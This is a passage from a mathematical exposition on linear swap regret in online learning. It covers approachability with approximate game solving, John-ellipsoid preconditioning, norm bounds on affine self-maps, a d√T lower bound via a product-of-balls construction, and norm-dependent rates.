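The error of a pair (p, ℓ*) is its duality gap, which is the maximum payoff over all ℓ when p is fixed, minus the minimum payoff over all actions when ℓ* is fixed. The gap is zero exactly when both strategies are optimal. If it is at most ε, the earlier argument gives ⟨U, κ − s⟩ ≤ ε instead of ⟨U, κ − s⟩ ≤ 0.

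How much this matters depends on the scale of the game. Anagnostides and colleagues divide U by the number of rounds played so far, so that the learner solves the game for κ̄ − s̄. By their approximate version of the Pythagorean lemma,

distance from κ̄ to S ≤ 2G/√T + √ε,

so ε again has to be of order 1/T. Anagnostides and colleagues state the last term as ε instead of √ε and conclude that an error of order 1/√T is small enough. An example on the interval shows that it is not.

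Suppose that in every round the learner plays p = −1 + √ε and uses ℓ* = 1 − √ε, while the loss is always 1. Then κ − s = (0, √ε) in every round, so κ̄ − s̄ = (0, √ε) too. The payoff of the game is √ε · ℓ, whatever p is. The best ℓ gives a payoff of √ε and ℓ* gives √ε − ε, so the error is exactly ε. But the learner loses √ε more per round than it would by always playing −1, so its regret is √ε · T. With ε = 1/√T, the regret would grow like T^(3/4).

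The learner can relax the requirement by scaling U to length 1 before it solves the game. An error of ε then allows ⟨U, κ − s⟩ to be at most ε‖U‖, and

‖new U‖² ≤ ‖U‖² + 2ε‖U‖ + 4G².

By induction, the length of U after T rounds is at most 2G√T + εT, so κ̄ is within 2G/√T + ε of S. An error ε of order 1/√T is now small enough. The simulation method achieves this error in a number of steps proportional to T per round, or T² over the whole game.

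Garber and Massalha obtain the same additive ε, also with order T² oracle calls in total, for a version of Blackwell's algorithm that uses online gradient descent to pick directions from the unit ball. Their method avoids projecting onto the target set but must maximise linear functions over it, which is hard for the target set S used in swap regret.

Some action sets are themselves hard to optimise over, such as the set of all mixtures of Hamiltonian cycles in a graph. If all payoffs are nonnegative costs and an approximation algorithm finds actions at most α times as costly as the best, the learner can still approach the set of payoffs that are no larger in any coordinate than α times some point of the target set. This guarantee does not carry over directly to swap regret, because the entries of ℓ⊗p can be negative and a smaller entry is not always better.

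## How do norm bounds give a rate of d√T?

Response-based approachability keeps linear swap regret to at most 4GR√T, where G is the largest norm of a payoff (ℓ⊗p, ℓ) and R is the largest norm of an affine self-map (M, a). Both norms depend on the coordinates used to describe the actions, and can be very large if those are chosen badly. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore choose good coordinates before play begins, using the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a convex set. In these coordinates G and R are both at most of order √d, so the regret is at most of order d√T.

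### A cube with one long side

Let P be the cube [−1, 1]^d and let L be its polar set, the vectors whose coordinates have absolute values summing to at most 1. The longest loss vector has length 1 and the longest action, a corner of the cube, has length √d, so G = √(d+1). An affine map x ↦ Mx + a sends the cube into itself exactly when, for every i, |aᵢ| and the absolute values in row i of M sum to at most 1. The squares of these entries then sum to at most 1 for each of the d rows, so ‖(M, a)‖² is at most d. The identity map attains this bound, so R = √d.

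Now multiply the first coordinate of every action by 1000. To keep the losses the same, divide the first coordinate of every loss vector by 1000. The longest loss vector still has length 1, because the other coordinates have not changed, but the corners are now more than 1000 away from the origin. Some self-maps grow as well. The swap "do for the first choice what you did for the second" used to have an entry of 1 in the first row of its matrix, and now has an entry of 1000. For d = 100, the numbers are:

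| Action set | G | R | Bound on the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 10.05 | 10 | 402√T |
| Cube with one side 1000 times longer | 1000.05 | 1000.05 | 4,000,398√T |

The bound for the stretched cube is about 10,000 times larger, although the learner faces the same decisions. A single round can add at most 2 to the regret, so a bound is informative only if it is below 2T. The bound falls below 2T after about 40,000 rounds for the original cube and about 4 trillion for the stretched cube.

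Stretching all sides equally, for example by a factor of 1000, also makes the bound worse, because the matrix M of each self-map stays the same but the constant a becomes 1000 times longer.

### Why the regret stays the same

Let A be any invertible d×d matrix. Replace every action p by p′ = Ap and every loss vector ℓ by ℓ′ = A⁻ᵀℓ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. If p lists quantities and ℓ lists prices, a simple example is to count in grams instead of kilograms and to quote prices per gram. The total cost does not change, and the same is true for any A:

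⟨ℓ′, p′⟩ = ⟨A⁻ᵀℓ, Ap⟩ = ⟨ℓ, A⁻¹Ap⟩ = ⟨ℓ, p⟩.

The swaps need converting too. For an affine self-map φ of P, define

φ′(p′) = Aφ(A⁻¹p′).

This map returns to the old coordinates, applies φ and converts the result to the new coordinates. It sends the new action set AP into itself. If φ(p) = Mp + a, then φ′ has the matrix AMA⁻¹ and the constant Aa. Since one can undo the conversion, every affine self-map of AP comes from exactly one affine self-map of P. The loss after the swap is also the same as before:

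⟨ℓ′, φ′(p′)⟩ = ⟨A⁻ᵀℓ, Aφ(p)⟩ = ⟨ℓ, φ(p)⟩.

Every term in the definition of linear swap regret therefore keeps its value. The learner can choose whichever coordinates give the smallest bound:

1. Before the first round, choose A.
2. Run the algorithm with the action set AP and the loss set A⁻ᵀL.
3. Whenever the algorithm picks p′, play A⁻¹p′.
4. Whenever a loss vector ℓ arrives, pass A⁻ᵀℓ to the algorithm.

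Changing variables in this way before an algorithm starts is called preconditioning. It affects the learner's actions as well as the proof, because the algorithm chooses each action using inner products between payoffs, which the new coordinates change.

Continuous exponential weights over End(P) does not need preconditioning. Its weights depend only on the losses of the self-maps, and a linear change of coordinates multiplies all volumes by the same factor. The weighted average is therefore the same self-map in any coordinates, which is why the algorithm's regret bound does not contain G or R.

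No choice of A can make R smaller than √d. The identity is always a self-map, and since AIA⁻¹ = I, its norm is √d in every coordinate system. At best, a choice of A brings R down to about √d without making G large.

### John's theorem

A convex body is a compact convex set with interior points. Fritz John published a proof in 1948 that every convex body contains exactly one ellipsoid of maximum volume, called its John ellipsoid. A body is in John's position if this ellipsoid is the unit ball centred at 0. A shift and an invertible linear map can bring any convex body into John's position. A symmetric body, one that contains −p whenever it contains p, needs no shift.

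The theorem also describes where the ball touches the boundary of a body in John's position. There are contact points ξ₁, …, ξₘ, all of length 1, and positive weights c₁, …, cₘ such that

Σᵢ cᵢξᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ cᵢ ξᵢ⊗ξᵢ = I.

The second equation is called the decomposition of the identity. It implies that

‖x‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ⟨x, ξᵢ⟩² for every vector x,

so the weighted contact points can be used to measure lengths in the same way as perpendicular coordinate axes. The diagonal entries of each ξᵢ⊗ξᵢ sum to ‖ξᵢ‖² = 1, and those of I sum to d, so the weights cᵢ add up to d.

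The cube's contact points are the centres of its 2d faces, each with weight ½. An equilateral triangle around the unit disc touches it at the midpoints of the three sides, each with weight ⅔.

The decomposition holds because no ellipsoid of larger volume than the ball fits inside the set. If all the contact points lay close to one plane, for example, one could gain volume by stretching the ball perpendicular to that plane and shrinking it slightly in the other directions. The contact points must therefore be spread evenly enough around the ball to prevent every such change.

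At a contact point ξᵢ, the tangent plane of the ball is the only plane that can have all of P on one side. Therefore ⟨p, ξᵢ⟩ ≤ 1 for every p in P. If P is symmetric, the same holds for −p, so |⟨p, ξᵢ⟩| ≤ 1 and

‖p‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ⟨p, ξᵢ⟩² ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ = d.

A symmetric body in John's position contains the ball of radius 1 and lies inside the ball of radius √d. No smaller outer radius works for every such body, since the corners of the cube [−1, 1]^d are at distance √d from the origin.

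Without symmetry, the outer radius can be as large as d. To see that it is never larger, note that the sum

Σᵢ cᵢ(1 − ⟨p, ξᵢ⟩)(‖p‖ + ⟨p, ξᵢ⟩)

has no negative terms. Multiplying out and using the two equations for the contact points gives d‖p‖ − ‖p‖², so ‖p‖ ≤ d. The corners of a regular simplex in John's position are exactly this far from the centre.

### The norm of a self-map

Anagnostides and colleagues use the contact points to prove that every affine self-map φ(p) = Mp + a of a convex body in John's position satisfies

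‖M‖² ≤ d + ‖a‖².

For the proof, take any contact point ξᵢ. Since φ(p) lies in P,

⟨Mp + a, ξᵢ⟩ ≤ 1 for every p in P.

The left side equals ⟨p, Mᵀξᵢ⟩ + ⟨a, ξᵢ⟩. Because P contains the unit ball, one can choose p to be the unit vector in the direction of Mᵀξᵢ. (If Mᵀξᵢ = 0, choose p = 0.) This gives

‖Mᵀξᵢ‖ ≤ 1 − ⟨a, ξᵢ⟩.

It remains to combine these inequalities. Applying the formula for ‖x‖² to each column of M and adding up the results, one gets ‖M‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ‖Mᵀξᵢ‖². Hence

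‖M‖² ≤ Σᵢ cᵢ(1 − ⟨a, ξᵢ⟩)² = Σᵢ cᵢ − 2⟨a, Σᵢ cᵢξᵢ⟩ + Σᵢ cᵢ⟨a, ξᵢ⟩² = d + ‖a‖².

The middle term vanishes because the weighted contact points sum to zero.

If P is symmetric, it contains 0, so a = φ(0) lies in P and has length at most √d. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that ‖M‖ ≤ √(2d), and they use √(2d) for R in their explicit constants. But R is the norm of the pair (M, a), and √(2d) bounds only the norm of M. Including ‖a‖² ≤ d gives R ≤ √(2d + d) = √(3d).

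One can improve this to R = √d by using symmetry a second time. Since φ(p) now satisfies |⟨φ(p), ξᵢ⟩| ≤ 1, the same argument gives

‖Mᵀξᵢ‖ ≤ 1 − |⟨a, ξᵢ⟩|.

Write t for |⟨a, ξᵢ⟩|, which is at most 1. Then (1 − t)² = 1 − 2t + t² ≤ 1 − t², because t² ≤ t. Adding up with the weights cᵢ gives ‖M‖² ≤ d − ‖a‖², or

‖M‖² + ‖a‖² ≤ d.

So for a symmetric body in John's position, no affine self-map has a larger norm than the identity, even when the norm includes the constant term. A map with a large constant term must have a correspondingly small matrix. For example, the constant map to a corner of the cube has ‖a‖² = d and M = 0.

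### Why two balls are not enough

The proof uses the contact points as well as the fact that P lies between the balls of radius 1 and √d. Anagnostides and colleagues use an ellipsoid to show that the two balls alone would give a weaker bound. For even d, half of the ellipsoid's semi-axes have length √d and the other half have length 1, so it contains the unit ball and lies inside the ball of radius √d.

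Pair each long axis with a short one, and write x for the coordinate along the long axis and y for the coordinate along the short one. The map that sends each pair

(x, y) → (√d·y, x/√d)

exchanges the long and short axes and adjusts their lengths, so it sends the ellipsoid onto itself. Each of the d/2 pairs contributes d + 1/d to the squared norm of the matrix, so

‖M‖² = (d² + 1)/2.

For d = 100 the norm is about 71, compared with 10 for the identity. The norm is of order d, and the regret bound would be of order d^(3/2)√T.

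For a symmetric set between the two balls, ‖M‖ is at most d. For a unit vector p, Mp is half the difference between φ(p) and φ(−p), so its length is at most √d. Each of the d columns of M therefore has length at most √d, which gives the bound.

The ellipsoid is not in John's position, because the largest ellipsoid it contains is itself, not the unit ball. Preconditioning turns it into a ball. The map then exchanges coordinates and has norm √d.

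### The payoffs and the d√T bound

The losses are scaled so that |⟨ℓ, p⟩| ≤ 1. If P is symmetric and in John's position, it contains the unit vector in the direction of ℓ. The loss of this action is ‖ℓ‖, so ‖ℓ‖ ≤ 1. Since also ‖p‖ ≤ √d,

‖(ℓ⊗p, ℓ)‖ = ‖ℓ‖√(‖p‖² + 1) ≤ √(d+1).

Putting G ≤ √(d+1) and R = √d into 4GR√T gives, for every symmetric convex body,

linear swap regret ≤ 4√(d(d+1))·√T.

This is about 4d√T when d is large, and never more than 4√2·d√T. Anagnostides and colleagues stated the bound as 8d√T in their first version, using √(2d) for R. The sharper count shows that 8d√T is correct, including the constant.

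The cube is already in John's position, so the algorithm needs no preconditioning. With d = 100 and T = 10⁶, the total regret is at most about 402,000, or about 0.40 per round, while the largest possible average regret is 2. To halve the bound on average regret, the learner has to play four times as many rounds.

The same calculation gives a better rate on some sets. If P and L are both the unit ball, the longest action has length 1 instead of √d. Then G = √2, and the regret is at most 4√(2d)·√T, which grows like √d rather than d. For the same d and T, the average regret is at most about 0.06. In general, G in John's position is at most √(r² + 1), where r is the length of the longest action. The factor d in the theorem arises when the set extends far beyond its John ellipsoid, as the cube does at its corners.

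### Sets without symmetry

When P is not symmetric, putting P itself in John's position can leave actions of length d, which makes G too large. Anagnostides and colleagues instead use the convex hull of P and its mirror image,

Q = conv(P, −P),

and choose A so that Q is in John's position. The set Q only serves to choose the coordinates. The learner still plays actions in P, and the best responses are still points of P.

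Every action p lies in Q, so ‖p‖ ≤ √d. The condition |⟨ℓ, p⟩| ≤ 1 holds on P, so it also holds on −P and on all of Q. Since Q contains the unit ball, ‖ℓ‖ ≤ 1. These two norm bounds give the same payoff bound as before, G ≤ √(d+1).

An affine self-map φ(p) = Mp + a of P may send points of −P outside Q, but if P contains 0, then φ/3 is always a self-map of Q. Every point of Q is a mixture of points of P and −P, so it is enough to check that φ/3 sends both sets into Q.

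- For p in P, the point φ(p)/3 lies on the segment from 0 to φ(p), which is inside P.
- For −p in −P, one has (−Mp + a)/3 = ⅓(−φ(p)) + ⅔a. Since a = φ(0) is in P and −φ(p) is in −P, this is a mixture of two points of Q.

By the bound for symmetric bodies, φ/3 has norm at most √d, so φ has norm at most 3√d.

A triangle shows that the factor 3 is necessary. Let P have the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that Q is the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1. The affine map that sends (0, 0) to (1, 0) and both other corners to (0, 1) is

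φ(x, y) = (1 − x − y, x + y).

It sends (−1, 0), a corner of −P, to (2, −1). The absolute values of the new point's coordinates sum to 3, so we have to divide by exactly 3 to bring it back to the diamond.

For the regret, one could put R ≤ 3√d into 4GR√T and get about 12d√T. But the factor 4R in that formula comes from bounding the norm of (I, 0) − (M, a) by 2R, and the identity has norm √d, not 3√d. The difference therefore has norm at most √d + 3√d = 4√d. Since the distance from κ̄ to S is at most 2G/√T,

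linear swap regret ≤ 2G√T · 4√d ≤ 8√(d(d+1))·√T.

The norm bound needs the assumption that P contains 0. Let P be the rectangle of points (x, y) with x between 100 and 101 and y between −1 and 1. The map (x, y) → (x, 2x − 201) sends P into itself. The set Q is a long rectangle in which x runs from −101 to 101, and dividing x by 101 puts it in John's position. In these coordinates the second output of the map is 202x′ − 201, where x′ = x/101. The map's norm is therefore more than 280, far above 3√2. Moving P further from the origin can make the norm arbitrarily large.

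The learner can avoid the problem by subtracting a fixed c in P from every action. This subtracts ⟨ℓ, c⟩ from both the learner's loss and the loss after a swap in each round, so the regret is unchanged. The losses can now lie between −2 and 2. Halving them restores the scaling but also halves the regret, so the bound for the original losses doubles to 16√(d(d+1))·√T, which still grows as d√T.

### Computing the coordinates

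The learner computes the John ellipsoid once, before the first round. Suppose a symmetric polytope consists of the points x with |⟨gᵢ, x⟩| ≤ 1 for a list of vectors g₁, …, gₘ. Describe an ellipsoid as the image of the unit ball under a symmetric matrix B with positive eigenvalues. The largest value of ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ on the ellipsoid is ‖Bgᵢ‖, so one has to solve

maximise log det B subject to ‖Bgᵢ‖ ≤ 1 for every i.

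The determinant of B is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid, and its logarithm is a concave function of B. Finding the ellipsoid is a convex optimisation problem with one constraint for each gᵢ, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. The preconditioning matrix is A = B⁻¹.

The method needs an explicit description of the polytope, because finding the exact John ellipsoid with only a membership oracle can take exponentially many queries. One example is the unit ball with a hidden cap removed, which also makes it hard to test membership in End(P). The full ball is its own John ellipsoid, but removing a cap changes the John ellipsoid. An algorithm that finds the exact ellipsoid would therefore also detect the cap, which takes 2^d membership queries in the worst case.

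Sets without symmetry pose a further difficulty. The optimisation problem needs the inequalities of Q, and Q may have exponentially more of them than P. For example, the simplex with corners 0 and the d unit vectors has only d + 1 inequalities, but its Q is the set of vectors whose coordinates have absolute values summing to at most 1, which needs 2^d inequalities.

If the corners of P are listed, the smallest ellipsoid that encloses Q is a good substitute. It depends only on the corners, and it is also the solution of a convex optimisation problem. In coordinates where this ellipsoid is the unit ball, the points where Q touches the ball decompose the identity in the same way as before. For a self-map of Q, both Mξᵢ + a and −Mξᵢ + a are at most 1 long. Averaging their squared lengths gives ‖Mξᵢ‖² + ‖a‖² ≤ 1, and adding up over the contact points gives

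‖M‖² + d‖a‖² ≤ d.

So self-maps of Q again have norm at most √d. Actions now have length at most 1 and loss vectors have length at most √d, so G ≤ √(2d). The regret bound is therefore at most √2 times the bound in John's position.

When the learner can compute neither ellipsoid, it can use isotropic position, which random sampling with a membership oracle finds approximately in polynomial time. The points of P then have mean 0 and identity covariance, so the average of ‖Mx + a‖² over all x in P is ‖M‖² + ‖a‖². Since P lies inside the ball of radius d + 1, every self-map satisfies ‖(M, a)‖ ≤ d + 1. We also have ‖ℓ‖ ≤ 1, because P contains the unit ball and the loss varies by at most 2 over P. The largest payoff norm is therefore of order d, and the regret is of order d²√T. This is a factor of d worse than d√T, but much better than the d⁴√T that Daskalakis and colleagues proved for their ellipsoid-based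 algorithm.

### From d^(3/2)√T to d√T

In April 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved a rate of d√T for symmetric sets but only d^(3/2)√T for general ones. For general sets, they put P itself in John's position, where actions can have length d. They allowed only swaps of the form p → Mp, for which ‖M‖ ≤ √d, so the product of the two norms is of order d^(3/2). A later version of the paper improved the rate for general sets.

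Leaving out the constant makes this result weaker than it seems, because a set in John's position contains 0 and the learner has no regret if it always plays 0. However, the April theorem allowed a wider range of losses. It required ⟨ℓ, p⟩ ≤ 1 with no lower bound, so the loss on a set in John's position can be as low as −d.

The May 2026 version introduced Q and the factor ⅓, and reached d√T for general convex sets with the constant included. The published paper's abstract states this rate for sets preconditioned with the John ellipsoid. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026) later also lists the result under "John-preconditioned convex sets".

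The May text still contains a figure from the first version, 16d³/ε², for the number of rounds needed to bring the average regret down to ε. This figure follows from a regret of 4d^(3/2)√T. A regret of order d√T requires only on the order of d²/ε² rounds, as Anagnostides and colleagues write in their appendix. For a symmetric set with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the old formula gives 1.6 billion rounds, while the bound 4√(d(d+1))·√T gives about 16 million. The improvement over the d⁸/ε² rounds of Daskalakis and colleagues is therefore of order d⁶, rather than the d⁵ stated in the May text.

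## Can any algorithm beat d√T?

No algorithm can beat d√T by more than a constant factor on every action set when the number of rounds T is large. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that, for T of order d⁴ or more, there is a symmetric convex set on which an adversary can make any learner incur expected linear swap regret of order d√T.

The theorem concerns a particular hard set, not every symmetric set, although the version before the proof could be read as covering them all. On the unit ball, for example, the response-based algorithm has regret at most 4√(2d)·√T.

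The cube [−1, 1]^d also allows a better rate. Each output coordinate of an affine self-map of the cube is a mixture of 2d + 2 choices: copy an input coordinate, copy its negative, or output 1 or −1. Every affine self-map is therefore a mixture of N = (2d + 2)^d maps. Using exponential weights over these N maps to select the self-maps in the fixed-point reduction gives regret at most √(2T log N) = √(2dT log(2d + 2)). For d = 100 this is about 33√T, compared with 402√T from the norm bounds.

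### The hard set and its swaps

The hard set is the product of two d-dimensional balls, so it has dimension 2d. The ℓ₁ ball B₁ contains the vectors whose coordinates have absolute values summing to at most 1, and the ℓ∞ ball B∞ is the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. An action is a pair (x, z) with x in B₁ and z in B∞. A loss is a pair (y, w) with y in B∞ and w in B₁, and the learner loses ⟨y, x⟩ + ⟨w, z⟩. This number lies between −2 and 2, so the losses must be halved to restore the usual scaling. Halving the losses and doubling the dimension affect only constants.

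The proof needs only swaps of the form

(x, z) → (Ax + a, Mx),

where x → Ax + a is a self-map of B₁ and M is any d×d matrix with entries between −1 and 1. Coordinate j of Mx is Σᵢ Mⱼᵢxᵢ, whose absolute value is at most Σᵢ|xᵢ| ≤ 1, so Mx always lies in the cube. The swap ignores z and computes its replacement from x. For a self-map of the cube alone, the absolute values in each row of the matrix can sum to at most 1. Here all d² entries can be 1 or −1 at the same time.

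One can choose (A, a) and M separately, so the linear swap regret is at least R₁ + R₂, with

R₁ = max over (A, a) of Σₜ ⟨yₜ, xₜ − Axₜ − a⟩,

R₂ = max over M of Σₜ ⟨wₜ, zₜ − Mxₜ⟩.

The adversary uses y to make the learner move between many vertices of B₁, and w to make this movement costly.

### Forcing the learner to move

Let eᵢ be the vertex of B₁ with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. The adversary divides the game into d periods of T/d rounds and keeps y constant within each period. For d = 4, the losses of the vertices are:

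| Period | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −½ | −½ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −½ |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In period k the best vertex is eₖ, and the vertices that were best earlier no longer yield any gain. At the end of each period the adversary calculates R₁ so far. If R₁ exceeds d√T, the adversary sets y to 0 for the rest of the game, which preserves the regret.

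A learner who always played e₄ against the losses in the table would finish with no external regret, because e₄ has the lowest total loss. But at the end of period 1 this learner is T/8 behind e₁, and the adversary stops there if T/8 exceeds d√T. With d periods the gap is T/(2d), which exceeds d√T when T > 4d⁴, hence the condition on T.

Suppose the adversary never stops. Then R₁ is at most d√T at the end of every period, which limits the learner in two ways.

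- Always playing e_d gives a loss of at most −½ per round. The learner's total loss from y is therefore at most −T/2 + d√T.
- Consider the swap that moves all weight on eₖ₊₁, …, e_d to eₖ. Before period k these vertices all had the same loss as eₖ, so the swap changes nothing there. In period k it saves ½ per unit of weight. The total weight on later vertices during period k is therefore at most 2d√T.

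The learner's loss in a round of period k is −xₖ − ½(xₖ₊₁ + … + x_d). Adding up all d periods, the total weight on the currently best vertex is at least

T/2 − d√T − d · d√T = T/2 − d(d + 1)√T.

If T ≥ 16d²(d + 1)², this is at least T/4. Each round contributes at most 1 to the total, so the learner puts a weight of at least ⅛ on the currently best vertex in at least T/8 rounds.

A vertex eᵢ is well used if xᵢ ≥ ⅛ in at least T/(16d) rounds. The other vertices account for fewer than T/16 of the T/8 rounds, so the well-used vertices account for more than T/16. Each accounts for at most the T/d rounds of its own period, so there are at least d/16 of them. A slightly more careful count gives the d/15 that Anagnostides and colleagues state.

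### Making the movement costly

In each round the adversary picks two different coordinates at random and sets w to ½ in one, −½ in the other and 0 elsewhere. The expected value of ⟨w, z⟩ is 0 whatever z the learner plays. After the swap, the total loss from w is Σᵢⱼ MⱼᵢZᵢⱼ, where

Zᵢⱼ = Σₜ xₜ,ᵢ wₜ,ⱼ.

The best M in hindsight has Mⱼᵢ = −1 where Zᵢⱼ is positive and Mⱼᵢ = 1 where Zᵢⱼ is negative. The expected value of R₂ is therefore that of Σᵢⱼ |Zᵢⱼ|.

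For a well-used vertex eᵢ, at least T/(16d) rounds have xᵢ ≥ ⅛. The random loss is nonzero in coordinate j in a fraction 2/d of the rounds, so Zᵢⱼ contains about T/(8d²) terms of size at least 1/16 with random signs. Like a random walk with that many steps, the sum typically has size of order √T/d. There are at least d/15 well-used vertices and d coordinates j, which gives order d² pairs and

R₂ of order d² · √T/d = d√T.

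To bound |Zᵢⱼ| rigorously, Anagnostides and colleagues give each term a fresh random sign and apply Khintchine's inequality, by which a sum of fixed numbers with random signs has an expected absolute value of at least a constant times their Euclidean length. Adding the signs this way assumes that they leave the distribution of Zᵢⱼ unchanged, which can fail if the learner reacts to earlier losses. For example, suppose the first term is 1 or −1, and the learner uses vertex eᵢ a second time only after a 1. The sum is then 2, 0 or −1, but fresh signs could also make it −2 or 1.

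The lemma remains true, by a different argument. Stop the sum Zᵢⱼ when its accumulated variance reaches a small multiple of T/d². Later terms have mean zero and cannot lower its expected absolute value, so the learner gains nothing by waiting for the sum to return to zero. At the stopping point, provided eᵢ is well used with at least some fixed probability, the expected square of the sum is of order T/d² and its expected fourth power is at most of order T²/d⁴. Writing E for expected value, Hölder's inequality gives

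E|Z| ≥ (E Z²)^(3/2) / (E Z⁴)^(1/2),

which is of order √T/d.

R₁ is never negative, because the identity is one of the swaps. If the adversary stops with probability at least ½, the expected value of R₁ is at least ½d√T. Otherwise, at least d/15 vertices are well used with probability at least ½, and R₂ is of order d√T. Together, these cases give a lower bound of order d√T with a constant below 1/1000. The constant in the upper bound for symmetric sets is about 4, so the two bounds agree only up to a constant factor.

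### Why moving strengthens the benchmark

If x stays at one vertex, Mx is a single point of the cube, and choosing the best point reduces the loss by about 0.56√(dT) when the losses are random. If the learner divides its time evenly among k vertices, the swap can map each one to a different corner of the cube, and the reduction is about 0.56√(kdT). For d = 100, the reduction grows from about 5.6√T with one vertex to about 56√T with all 100. Playing the average of the vertices in every round does not have this effect, because Mx is again a single point.

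A learner who plays eₖ throughout period k therefore has R₁ = 0 but a large R₂. Staying at one vertex would keep R₂ smaller, but the adversary's choice of y makes that even worse for the learner.

Blum and Mansour had already described this effect on the simplex. Their example divides the game into N equal periods. Fair coin tosses determine the losses of N actions, except that action i has loss 1 with probability ½ − 1/T during period i. Switching to the best action in each period minimises the expected loss, but gives swap regret of order √(TN log N). Playing one action throughout increases the expected total loss by less than 1 and reduces the swap regret to order √(T log N).

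### The separation from the simplex

The lower bound for the product set exceeds Blum and Mansour's upper bound of √(Td log d) for the simplex with d actions by a factor of order √(d/log d). Linear swap regret is therefore harder to minimise on some convex sets than on the simplex.

To see where the factor comes from, suppose the learner divides its time evenly among d vertices. On the simplex, a swap replaces each vertex with one of d options. Against random losses, the best replacement for one vertex reduces the loss by order √((T/d) log d), which adds up to √(Td log d) over all d vertices. On the product set, a swap assigns each vertex a corner of the cube, which means choosing d signs. The best corner reduces the loss by order √T for each vertex, or d√T in total.

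The simplex rate is close to the best possible. Blum and Mansour proved a lower bound of order √(TN) for N actions, using an adversary who gives a loss of 1 to any action the learner has already played 8T/N times. This forces the learner to spread its play over many actions, and random losses then make each of them worth swapping. *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* (Ito, 2020) added the missing factor √(log N) when N is very large and T is between 4N log N and N^(3/2)/(256 log N). Both results measure regret on the actions the learner draws at random, which favours the adversary more than measuring it on the learner's probabilities, the method used in the bound for the product set.

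The lower bound also shows that when T is large, no algorithm can improve on the Õ(d√T) worst-case rate of Gordon and colleagues' 2008 reduction by more than logarithmic factors.

The bound assumes an adversary, and regret can grow more slowly when the other players are also learning. If all players of a polyhedral game use Pollatos and Marchesi's rule, linear swap regret grows like T^(1/3) up to logarithmic factors.

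### Shorter horizons

For two balls of dimension 100, the condition T ≥ 16d²(d + 1)² requires about 1.6 billion rounds. The upper bound for the same set, whose dimension is 200, is already non-trivial after about 160,000 rounds. The proof does not rule out a better algorithm when T is between these two values.

For T below order d⁴, simpler arguments still give weaker lower bounds. The random losses w force an external regret of order √(dT) on the cube when T is at least d. Another bound comes from restarting a short-horizon algorithm repeatedly to cover a longer horizon. The total regret is at most the sum of the regrets in the separate runs, so the lower bound at T of order d⁴ implies a regret of at least order T/d for every shorter horizon. Together, these lower bounds are within a factor of order √d of the known upper bound.

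At T = 16d²(d + 1)², an average regret of d/√T equals 1/(4(d + 1)), so the theorem shows that a learner needs on the order of d²/ε² rounds to reach average regret ε, but only for ε below about 1/d. For a fixed accuracy such as ε = 0.1 in high dimension, the external-regret bound shows only that the learner needs on the order of d/ε² rounds, and it is open whether d²/ε² are necessary.

Anagnostides and colleagues suggest that adapting certain algorithms for the simplex to linear swap regret might beat d√T when T is small relative to the dimension. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) and *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) introduced these algorithms, which, according to Fishelson and Mohri, reach average swap regret ε in (log d/ε)^(O(1/ε)) rounds. For fixed ε this is a power of log d, whereas Blum and Mansour's algorithm needs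 on the order of d log d rounds. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* also gives a lower bound of order min{T/log T, √(d^(1−o(1))T)}, where o(1) tends to zero. The first term is smaller until T is roughly d, after which the bound grows with the square root of T.

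## How does the choice of norm change the dependence on dimension?

On the cube with d = 100, the norm bounds guarantee linear swap regret of at most 402√T, while exponential weights over a list of swaps guarantees at most 33√T. Much of the gap comes from how each method measures distance to the target. Blackwell's algorithm controls the Euclidean distance, which adds up the squares of all the learner's regrets, but only the largest regret matters.

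### Regret as a maximum

Suppose the learner compares itself with N deviations, and each coordinate of the payoff vector is the amount by which one deviation would have reduced the learner's loss. The regret is T times the largest coordinate of the average payoff, or 0 if no coordinate is positive. This equals T times the distance from the average payoff to the non-positive orthant in the maximum norm ℓ∞, which measures a vector by its largest absolute coordinate. If all N average regrets equal 1, this distance is 1, but the Euclidean distance is √N.

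The conversion of regret minimisers into approachability algorithms works for any norm, if the directions θ come from the part of the polar cone where the dual norm is at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so the directions in the Euclidean case come from a ball. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, so for the orthant, θ is a list of N nonnegative weights with sum at most 1. An online algorithm picks these weights, and its regret again bounds the learner's regret.

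Exponential weights suit this set of directions. They make θᵢ proportional to exp(ηRᵢ), where Rᵢ is the regret for deviation i so far and η is the step size. For external regret, ⟨θ, r⟩ = ⟨ℓ, p⟩ − ⟨ℓ, θ⟩, so the learner can force the half-space by playing p = θ. Regret matching differs only in using [Rᵢ]₊ in place of exp(ηRᵢ). With losses between −1 and 1 and the best η for a known T,

external regret ≤ √(2T log d),

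compared with 2√(dT) from the Euclidean argument. For 100 actions the two bounds are about 3√T and 20√T. For a million actions they are about 5√T and 2,000√T.

In 2015, Vianney Perchet's *Exponential Weight Approachability, Applications to Calibration and Regret Minimization* brought this idea into approachability, with a distance bound that depends on the logarithm of the dimension. Kwon (2020), in *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs*, gives a formula that covers both geometries. The direction θ maximises its total payoff so far minus a penalty h(θ), a method known as follow the regularised leader. If no payoff is larger than B in the chosen norm, h varies by at most ρ, and h is curved with strength σ in the dual norm, then

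distance ≤ 2B√(ρ/(σT)).

With the penalty ½‖θ‖² on the part of the Euclidean ball inside the polar cone, the method is Blackwell's algorithm for cones, with ρ = ½ and σ = 1. Switching to negative entropy on the simplex keeps σ = 1 and raises ρ to log N, but reduces B from the Euclidean length of the payoff vector to its largest coordinate.

Kwon applies the formula to load balancing, where the learner splits jobs over d machines and the cost is the ℓₚ norm of the vector of average loads. The average regret is at most

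(4/√T) · max{d^(1/p − 1/2), √(2e log d)}.

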